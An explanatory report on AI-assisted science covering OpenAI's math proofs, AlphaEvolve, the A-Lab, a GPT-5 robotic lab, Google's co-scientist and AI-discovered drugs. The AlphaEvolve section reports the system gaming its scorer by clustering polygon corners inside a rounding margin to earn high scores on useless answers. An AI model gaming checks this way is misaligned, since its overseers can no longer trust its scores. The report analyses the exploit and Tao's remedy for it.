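Outside mathematicians have checked only part of what remains. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one checked in Lean. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports that further papers needed correcting because of faults that had invalidated their conclusions. It also mentions a mathematician who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Nobody seems to have published a count of the results that outsiders have confirmed. Engadget described the batch as confirmed by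 OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times Australia reported that the group had not endorsed it.

At least one independent researcher has used the formal proofs. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and compared them with Lean's main library, which people have built up over years. Intermediate claims made the proof longer in 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% in the library. A good intermediate claim saves work because the proof can use it several times. Many of OpenAI's seem to serve no purpose, which doesn't make the proofs easier to learn from.

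OpenAI had set a stricter standard for release two months earlier. Each of the ten results it published on 1 August came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first in October too. This seems right, because although the advisory group had urged companies to publish promptly, OpenAI could have published the checked results at once and the others as their Lean proofs were finished. If one in twenty of the 216 unchecked results is wrong, mathematicians must now find about eleven wrong ones by hand.

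Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Knowing how often the model produced a convincing but wrong proof would help even more, because readers could then judge how far to trust a proof that no one has checked.

Even a perfect Lean proof can't show that a result is new or important. Scientific American reported that experts had found ideas from recent papers in two of the most exciting August results, and that OpenAI had not properly cited those papers. People who know the literature still have to judge novelty and importance, and they can't read any faster than before.

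### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to prove that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a vortex that gets thinner and faster without limit. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D, and OpenAI claims C and D, the two in which the equations break down. About 10,000 AI agents worked together and found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write a Lean version and check it.

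Whether the problem is solved depends on whether the Lean code proves the theorem that the Clay Institute asked for. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the episode, found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code, looked for hidden assumptions and confirmed that the theorem matches. Proving a statement that somebody else wrote would reduce the doubt. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* already sets out all four statements in Lean, and if OpenAI proved a rival's version, it would be much harder to accuse it of choosing an easier theorem.

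In October, Bastounis and two colleagues showed that the Lean code doesn't follow the 166-page written paper. One step in the paper controls the size of a solution using four more derivatives (rates of change) of the input than of the output. The matching step in the Lean code needs five more, so it proves something slightly weaker. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The three say that the Lean check is no evidence that the paper is right, though they don't say that the paper is wrong.

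Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, while OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, written after a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society in late October. The problem is therefore probably solved, but readers still have to check the paper itself in the usual way. Soon after the announcement, Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

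Official acceptance will take longer. The Clay Institute's rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

The solution has taught mathematicians little so far. James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. This matters more than it would for a drug, because nobody was waiting to use the fact that the equations can break down. Researchers had hoped the proof would give them new tools for studying things like turbulence.

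### Showing a proof to experts first

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and released each in a different way. It posted a proof about the behaviour of waves directly online. It also published, with a Lean proof, an algorithm that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slowly any computer must solve certain logic puzzles. It brought in a group of computer scientists, including two of those who first proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain this result. They stressed that taking part did not mean they were certifying it.

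The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, but the company has shown the 1,147-page proof only to selected experts. A committee of five physicists will decide what to do with the proof, and wants to be convinced that it's correct before releasing it.

This is restricted release applied to an idea instead of a model. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the advisory group had recommended against it a day earlier. The group objected that choosing the first readers gives some mathematicians unequal access, lends the company their reputation and biases the selection. Its case is strong for pure mathematics. Keeping a dangerous idea secret can prevent harm, but a faulty proof of Yang–Mills theory would mostly waste its readers' time,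 and more readers would find the fault sooner. OpenAI also announced the result while withholding the proof, which let the claim spread while nobody outside the committee could test it.

Secrecy can also make other people rush. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried out their own milestone result because of a rumour that an AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

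### AlphaEvolve and the automatic scorer

A computer can often score a useful program, even though most such programs don't come with a theorem to prove. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses such scores to improve programs. A person supplies a starting program and a scorer, a second program that runs each candidate and returns a number. Language models propose changes to the code, and the scorer runs every new version. AlphaEvolve keeps the promising versions and gives them to the models to build on in the next round. The method can work even if most changes are useless, as long as the scorer is quick and the loop runs enough times.

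Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the way it assigns jobs to the computers in its data centres. A computer that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle, so a poor match between jobs and computers wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve searched for a short formula to rank the possible matches, scoring candidates in a simulation of the data centres that used records of past work. Google then tested the winning formula on more recent records not used in the search before using it across the company. Google reported that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, and that measurements after the launch agreed with the simulation.

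The figure comes from Google itself, but the trial was a good one. The simulation was realistic because it used real jobs, and the trial was easy to contain because no customer's work was at risk until the end. The formula was also short enough for engineers to read, and they could have gone back to the old one if it had failed. Most drugs and nearly all taxes are harder to test.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. In November 2025, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three colleagues reported trying AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and beat it on several.

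Tao also described how AlphaEvolve exploited mistakes in the scorers. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Computers usually round decimals, so the scorer accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny margin. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place. For example, if the margin is a billionth of a unit and a cluster of corners is a trillionth of a unit wide, all the corners in the cluster appear to be equally far from any corner outside it. The polygon got a high score but was useless for the problem.

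A smaller margin would not have helped, because the corners could have moved closer together. Tao's remedy was for scorers to use exact arithmetic, which leaves no margin to exploit. This works for polygons because mathematicians can say exactly what they want, which is harder to do for a data centre. If the scorer counted only wasted capacity, for example, a formula could score well by leaving the most awkward jobs waiting for ever. Testing on fresh records with the same score wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone would have to think of measuring how long jobs wait.

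## Autonomous laboratories that test an AI's predictions

A computer can test a program by running it, but someone has to make a new material to find out whether it can exist. An autonomous laboratory speeds up this slow work by using software to choose the experiments and robots to carry them out. The results guide the next choice. If software also decides what each result means, a mistake at that step can go unnoticed for a long time.

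### How the A-Lab worked

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the lab's 17-day attempt to make compounds that were only predictions in the data its software used.

The team chose its targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal properties. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy, because a compound tends to turn into such a mixture if one exists. The team picked compounds that were stable or very nearly so and that were missing from the main catalogue of crystals already made. It dropped anything radioactive, toxic or very rare, along with compounds that appeared in a standard handbook or in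 a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive in air. The team could easily get the ingredients for 57 of those 146.

For each target, the A-Lab started from recipes for similar compounds. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and another model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace for four hours, ground up the product and X-rayed it for eight minutes. Software then estimated which compounds the product contained. The attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

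When a recipe fell short, a program called ARROWS3 revised it. The program assumes that powders react two at a time, forming intermediate compounds on the way to the target. Turning some intermediates into the target releases so little energy that the reaction stalls. One calcium iron phosphate formed through two intermediates that left only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom to drive the last step. ARROWS3 found ingredients that formed a different intermediate and left 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%. The A-Lab also recorded every reaction between two compounds, so it could skip recipes that led to intermediates known to stall the reaction.

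The team originally claimed 41 new materials from 58 targets, or more than two a day. It later corrected this to 36 of 57. The recipes based on published work produced 30 of the 36, and ARROWS3 accounted for only the other six, which those recipes had failed to produce at all.

The team also learned from the 17 failures. Eleven involved reactions too slow to produce the target in four hours in a furnace, and two of these targets formed when people reground the powder and heated it further. Three failures pointed to errors in the database. For example, the laboratory caught a wrong prediction when every attempt to make one oxide of lanthanum and manganese produced another, which the database listed as highly unstable even though chemists have often made it.

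### Whether the materials were new

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The researchers, from Princeton University and University College London, examined all 43 claimed compounds (the original 41 and two that needed human help). They agreed that the A-Lab had made three of them as predicted, but other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. Five of the others were related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

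The way chemists identify a powder helps explain how this could happen. A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms, and X-rays that bounce off it reinforce each other at certain angles. A graph of the X-rays' strength at each angle therefore shows a series of peaks, which can help identify the crystal much like a fingerprint. In a method called Rietveld refinement, software calculates the peaks that a proposed crystal would produce, then adjusts details such as the spacing of the atoms until the calculated peaks fit the measured ones as closely as possible.

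The trouble comes from crystals in which two metals share the same set of positions. In an ordered crystal, the metals alternate like the colours on a chessboard, while in a disordered one, each position holds either metal at random. Both crystals have the same atoms on the same grid, so their X-ray patterns can look almost the same. Ordering may add a few small peaks or change the height of others. But metals with nearly the same number of electrons, such as tin and antimony, scatter X-rays almost equally, which makes these differences very hard to detect.

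The Materials Project lists only ordered crystals, because the usual calculations can't handle a position shared equally by two metals. If the real compound is disordered, the database may contain a hypothetical ordered version, which looks new because nobody has made it. The A-Lab then targets this version, mixes the right ingredients and makes the known disordered compound instead. The measured peaks nearly match the calculated ones, so the software reports a success.

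If the ordered and disordered versions would produce the same X-ray pattern, even a perfect match doesn't favor either one. Someone who gave the ordered version a 10% chance before the measurement should still give it 10% afterwards. The two malaria tests that used the same line of cells had a similar problem. Here, the calculation left out disorder and the X-rays often couldn't detect it, so the laboratory test was least able to catch the errors the prediction was most likely to contain.

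X-ray measurements could sometimes have shown whether a compound was ordered. The ordered version of one magnesium nickel oxide should produce a peak near 21 degrees, and the A-Lab's measurement has no such peak. For an oxide of magnesium, vanadium and copper, the peak that would show order is at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scan started at 10.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and many had several.

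| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The proposed crystal fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The critics had to trace the measurements from published graphs, so their fits are rough, and they don't claim to have identified every powder correctly. That uncertainty does little to support the A-Lab's original claim, because someone who announces a new material has to show that known materials don't explain the data equally well.

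### The correction

The A-Lab's creators first replied that the system fell short of human standards but offered "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". Leeman and colleagues answered that the data didn't prove even that.

A formal correction followed in 2026, more than two years after the 17-day experiments. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed a compound that had mistakenly been in the software's training data. They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes, leaving four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials", although a summary line in one archive still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

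So the claim of novelty is gone, but the authors still count 36 successes where the critics counted three. Much of the gap arises because the authors accept a target in either its ordered or its partly disordered form, while the critics want evidence of the structure that the database predicted.

The A-Lab's rule is reasonable for someone who just wants a powder with a certain composition, but it is a poor way to test the database, because making a disordered crystal doesn't show that the ordered one is stable. The corrected paper still says that its success rate shows how well calculations can identify materials that people can make. But the A-Lab tried only compounds chosen on the basis of the calculations, so nobody knows how many it would have made, under the same rule, from a list of compounds rejected on that basis. Among the compounds it did try, the ones with better calculated stability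 weren't clearly easier to make, though the range was narrow.

### GPT-5 and the glowing protein

In an experiment announced in February 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5, its leading model from the previous summer, to a robotic laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. In this process, technicians break open bacteria, keep an extract of the machinery that makes proteins, and add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with sugars, salts and other ingredients. The protein made in this experiment glows, which makes it easier to measure.

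In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used a green fluorescent protein as the test product. Samples with more of the protein glow more, and every plate included samples of known strength for comparison. The robots therefore measured almost exactly what the team cared about, and nobody had to identify the product.

GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures four times. A program rejected any design the robots couldn't carry out. The robots prepared the mixtures, usually left them for 20 hours, measured the glow and sent the results back to GPT-5. The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates for the whole project.

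People changed several things along the way:

| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Adjusted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and a paper with the best published recipe; improved the extract and the DNA |
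| 5 | 62 | Made no major change |
| 6 | 128 | Chose designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against experts' criteria |

Performance jumped in the fourth round, but GPT-5's new tools came at the same time as better extract and DNA, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Even before it read the paper, GPT-5 had suggested some of the cheap ingredients that the published recipe depends on.

GPT-5's cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram for the published recipe by Olsen and colleagues. The yield also rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre.

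GPT-5 was responsible for only part of that saving. The old recipe cost $1,676 a litre and the new one costs about $1,283 (422 × 3.04), a fall of $393. Extract and DNA made up over 90% of the old cost, so making every other ingredient free would have saved less than $168 a litre. More than half of the fall must therefore come from using less extract and DNA. Ginkgo's standard procedure, which people wrote, fixed those amounts for every well. GPT-5 did contribute to the higher yield, which is harder to achieve with less extract.

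The $698 figure also comes from another laboratory, which used its own extract and equipment. Running the old and new recipes side by side with the same extract would show how much of the improvement comes from the recipe.

The robots' tests weren't very realistic either. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, since mixtures usually produce more protein in tubes, probably because more oxygen gets in. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' tiny wells, the lowest yield there among the six best recipes.

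Only two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. In one, GPT-5's design would have overfilled the wells, and in the other, its unit-conversion error left only two sugars in each well. Serious faults were rare partly because the checking program rejected faulty designs. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, because some would fail the check. In the first three rounds, a language model acting as a senior scientist also graded the designs, but those with higher grades didn't clearly do better in the experiments.

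People wrote the robots' procedures, prepared the extract, and loaded the machines. They also dealt with ingredients that wouldn't stay dissolved and bought the new ones that GPT-5 proposed.

Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the improved mixture. When the team tried one of the six best recipes on twelve other proteins, six of the proteins showed up clearly in a standard test and nine in a more sensitive one. The mixture may therefore work poorly for a customer who wants a different protein, but a weak batch of protein does little harm. The same loop would need much stricter containment if it were designing viruses.

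### The Genesis Mission

The US government wants to connect AI to laboratories on a national scale. In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created the Genesis Mission and put the Department of Energy, which paid for most of the A-Lab, in charge of carrying it out. The aim is to double the productivity of science within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

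The centre of the plan is the American Science and Security Platform. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, describes it as a combination of powerful computers, secure access to data and tools for autonomous experiments. The priorities include nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials. The order also set a timetable:

| Time allowed | Due | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance |
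| 90 days | February 2026 | Identify the computers available |
| 120 days | March 2026 | Identify the first datasets and models |
| 240 days | July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories |
| 270 days | August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

The clearest public evidence concerns the August deadline. The department showed the platform at a summit on 22 July, about a month early. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the demonstration, after several delays, was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The video showed how researchers could choose an AI model and start using it without waiting for a purchase to go through. It did not show progress on a scientific challenge. But the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) only ordered the department to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability,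 so officials can fairly say they met the deadline.

Progress on the other tasks is harder for outsiders to judge because most of them require officials to identify or review things. The list of challenges, for example, goes to the president's science adviser. The funding is easier to see. By October 2026, the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) puts that month's larger awards at $159 million. In November, Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research to fund the mission.

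Access is wider than in Samuel Hammond's plan for air-gapped government data centres. Researchers sign in through their national laboratory, university or private company. The teams that won awards in July came from 342 institutions and get AI models, software agents and time on powerful computers.

The platform must meet federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil said his teams were using powerful AI to attack and defend their own systems. These measures protect the platform from theft and sabotage, but they don't test whether a discovery is real or whether a laboratory has only rediscovered a known material such as Naples yellow.

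Testing also comes late in the timetable. The order gave officials three months to find computers and eight to review robotic laboratories, and it set no date for building new laboratories. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium* reports that a public-private consortium supporting the mission has a working group on robotics. But if the laboratories stay that far behind the computers, the platform will mostly add to the backlog of untested predictions.

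## AI-proposed biology and medicines

AI systems can now suggest drugs within days, but testing those drugs in cells in a dish, then in animals, and then in patients still takes years.

### How Google's co-scientist ranks ideas

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) describes it as a virtual collaborator that helps scientists think of hypotheses and plan research. A scientist types in a goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a certain cancer, and several AI agents work on it. The agents all run on Gemini, Google's language model, but have different instructions.

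Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, explain how the agents divide the work. One agent reads papers and proposes hypotheses. A second acts as a peer reviewer and searches the literature for signs that a hypothesis is wrong or already known. A third runs a tournament among the hypotheses, and a fourth combines or rewrites the winners, which then compete again. Without a search tool, the reviewing agent let through ideas that looked new but were implausible.

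The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare themselves. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. When two hypotheses meet, the ranking agent compares them, often by simulating a debate between scientists, and picks a winner, which gains points while the other loses them. Under the standard Elo formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

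P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A hypothesis with 1,400 points should therefore beat one with 1,200 about 76% of the time.

Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses' ratings kept rising as the agents spent longer on a problem. However, Gemini both writes and judges the hypotheses, so the rise shows that later ones did better in Gemini's debates. They may not be more likely to be true. AlphaEvolve's scorers could also give undeserved high scores, but they ran the code they were scoring.

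Google also asked biomedical experts to rank four AI systems' answers to 11 research problems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. If there were no ties, the other three systems averaged about 2.55, and random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. The lead is small and based on only 11 problems, and Gottweis and colleagues want larger studies before anyone draws firm conclusions.

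### Leukaemia drugs and liver scarring

The laboratory tests are better evidence. Most were searches for drugs to treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. Finding a new use for an existing drug can save years, because doctors already know a lot about its side effects.

| Test | Tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that experts picked from the AI's top 30 | 5 | 3 slowed leukaemia cells |
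| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML | 3 | 1 slowed leukaemia cells |
| Combinations of drugs | 7 | Mostly reinforced each other in one cell line, with mixed results in another |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | Drugs against 2 reduced scarring |

Gottweis and colleagues report no comparison between the three-out-of-five result and results for drugs that the oncologists would have picked without the AI, or for drugs picked at random. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, so three out of five may not be unusual. One of the three was cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 after dozens of patients died from muscle breakdown.

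The most potent of the three, binimetinib, is an approved treatment for skin cancer. A concentration of about 2 nanomolar halved the cells' growth in most of the leukaemia lines. But in an earlier trial, binimetinib alone had done little for AML patients whose previous treatments had failed. The co-scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, it recommended the drug for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group that sounds much like the one in the earlier trial. Its reason was that binimetinib doesn't interact badly with the antifungal medicines such patients often need.

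The second test was harder because the AI had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against AML. Only KIRA6 worked. It halved the growth of one leukaemia line, KG-1a, at 10 nanomolar, and affected a control line without leukaemia only at 180 nanomolar. Gottweis and colleagues call this 18-fold gap promising, but two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, well above the dose that affected the control cells. KIRA6 is also a laboratory chemical that no regulator has approved, so it lacks the safety record that makes approved drugs attractive.

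For liver scarring, the test used organoids, which are small clumps of human cells that behave somewhat like a liver. They are more realistic than a single line of cells but have no bloodstream or immune system. Experts picked three of the AI's suggested targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat a cancer.

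Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who led this work, also tested drugs against two targets he had chosen himself, and those drugs had no effect. Five targets are too few to settle whether the AI chooses better than Peltz, but the leukaemia tests should have included the same kind of comparison. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist in March 2025 that the drugs the AI proposed were already well known to reduce scarring. If so, the organoid tests confirmed an effect that specialists could have looked up.

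### The bacterial-genetics test

The best-known test of the co-scientist involved phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can build heads but not tails, so they use tails from phages. Doctors care how cf-PICIs spread because they can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

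José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London asked how the same cf-PICIs came to be in different species of bacteria, when a phage's tail usually fits only a few kinds. After years of experiments, they found that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages, and each tail gives access to different bacteria. Before publishing this, they put the question to the co-scientist, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team chose a question with a known but unpublished answer because checking an AI's hypothesis from scratch can take decades.

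Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, he told the BBC. Google said it didn't.

A less dramatic explanation is that the co-scientist built on published work. It had a 2023 paper in which the Imperial researchers reported that cf-PICIs take phage tails. According to New Scientist, the team believed at the time that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages in the same cell. The AI may have got further because it ignored this assumption, which turned out to be wrong. Penadés agreed that all the findings needed were already in print, and credited the AI with putting them together.

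Most of the answer, though not all of it, was already in the literature. Asking how tail-stealing DNA gets into new species had also narrowed the search a good deal.

Combining published findings can still be useful. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist, noticed that one set of papers described how fish oil changes the blood, while another described similar changes as helpful in Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers. Hardly anyone had read both. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit. An AI that has read millions of papers should be very good at making such discoveries.

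Google could find out how much the co-scientist relied on the 2023 paper by running the same question many times with that paper and without it. The runs without it would need a model that hadn't learned the paper in training, which is harder to arrange. If the right answer came up in nine runs out of ten with the paper and in none without it, the AI was extending the paper by one step. One question can't show how often the co-scientist is right, but testing it on fifty questions, each from a different laboratory with an unpublished answer, would give a success rate.

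The co-scientist relies on papers that are free to read when it checks whether an idea is new, so it may miss that the idea has already been published behind a paywall. It also has little information about failed experiments, because scientists seldom publish them, so it could propose a drug that several laboratories have already tried without success.

### From trusted testers to wider use

Google first released the co-scientist only to scientists in its Trusted Tester Program, and described it as a tool for experts that was "not meant to automate the scientific process". This restricted release lasted about 15 months. In May 2026, Google began opening a version called Hypothesis Generation to individual researchers, who have to register their interest.

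Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that researchers from more than 100 institutions helped develop and test the system. Google also commissioned independent tests of whether the system could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and then added filters that flag unethical research goals. These steps tested the system much more than its ideas, and Google leaves users responsible for any decision they base on those ideas. Google's announcement lists successful projects but doesn't give the number of hypotheses the testers tried in a laboratory or the number that failed. With those numbers, a new user would know whether to expect one good idea in three or one in fifty.

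Most later results are of the same kind. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) describes how Filippo Menolascina used the co-scientist to look for drug combinations and to study why resmetirom, an approved liver drug, helps only some patients. Robin, a similar system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed treating a common cause of blindness with an eye drug sold in Japan. The drug improved the behaviour of eye cells in a dish. According to Nature Asia, treatments like this still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

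In August 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues reported in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* that they had connected the co-scientist to a partly automated reactor to make MXenes, which are sheets of material a few atoms thick. The product had "key structural similarities" to the material they wanted. The A-Lab's trouble with X-ray patterns is a reason to run more tests before announcing a success based on similarity.

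### Viruses designed by AI

Unlike drugs, some biological designs can copy themselves. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working phages (viruses that infect bacteria) whose whole genomes an AI had designed (King, Driscoll et al., *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*). They tested about 300 candidates, and 16 worked.

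To limit the danger, the team left viruses that infect people, animals or plants out of the AI's training data and grew the phages only in a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*.

Only the 16 successful designs in this trial needed containment, because the failed ones did nothing. In most drug testing, by contrast, the failures do the harm. The choice of host protected people during the experiment. Leaving out the data protects them for longer, because it makes the AI less able to design anything dangerous. But the Arc Institute publishes its models for anyone to download, so it can't supervise what other people do with them.

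### Rentosertib and the phases of a clinical trial

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further in testing than any of the co-scientist's suggestions. The disease scars the lungs and often kills within five years of diagnosis. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI program to rank proteins that might drive the scarring, chose an enzyme called TNIK, and used another program to design molecules to block it. Insilico says it went from choosing the enzyme to having a molecule ready for safety testing in about 18 months, a process that often takes several years.

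Cancer researchers had already made drugs to block the enzyme TNIK. The new idea was to use such a drug against lung scarring.

After tests in cells and animals, Insilico had to follow the same path as any other drug company:

| Stage | Who takes the drug | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 78 healthy volunteers in New Zealand, and more in China | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2a | 71 patients in China, for 12 weeks | Is it safe for patients, and does it seem to help? |
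| Phase 3 | Usually hundreds of patients or more, for about a year | Does it help enough to justify the risks? |

Xu, Ren and colleagues published the phase 2a results in June 2025, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. A computer randomly assigned each patient to one of four groups. Eighteen took 30 milligrams once a day, 18 took 30 milligrams twice a day, 18 took 60 milligrams once a day, and 17 took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group.

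The trial mainly tested safety. Fifteen of the 18 patients on the highest single dose had a medical problem during the trial, but so did 12 of the 17 on the placebo. Some patients on rentosertib stopped taking it because of liver trouble or diarrhoea.

Doctors also measured how much air each patient could blow out after a deep breath. Patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity, and the older drugs only slow the loss. The group on 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres, while the placebo group lost 20.

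That is encouraging, but the groups were tiny. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a gain of 11 millilitres to one of 186 for the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 for the placebo. The difference between the two groups is about 119 millilitres. A rough calculation that treats the groups as independent gives an interval for that difference of about −11 to 248, which just includes zero. The 60-milligram group was also the best of three, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it really is.

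Twelve weeks is short for a disease that develops over years, and all the patients were in China. Rentosertib therefore needs a larger, longer trial before it could become an ordinary treatment. Nintedanib, one of the older drugs, went through two phase 3 trials that each lasted a year and together included 1,066 patients.

Pamrevlumab, another drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows why regulators insist on a larger trial after a promising phase 2 result. In a phase 2 trial with 103 patients, which was larger and longer than rentosertib's, the drug clearly slowed the loss of lung capacity over 48 weeks. The phase 3 trial, with 356 patients, found no significant benefit, and the company stopped developing the drug for this disease in 2023.

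Most drugs fail in clinical trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, studied trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that, of the drugs that entered each phase, 52% got through phase 1, 29% through phase 2, and 58% through phase 3. About 8% of the drugs that started phase 1 passed the final review by regulators and reached patients.

AI-discovered drugs may do better than other drugs in phase 1 trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports 21 successes in 24 completed phase 1 trials, but only four successes in ten phase 2 trials. AI may therefore be good at designing molecules that patients can tolerate, but not yet much better than human researchers at working out what causes a disease, though ten phase 2 trials are too few to be sure.

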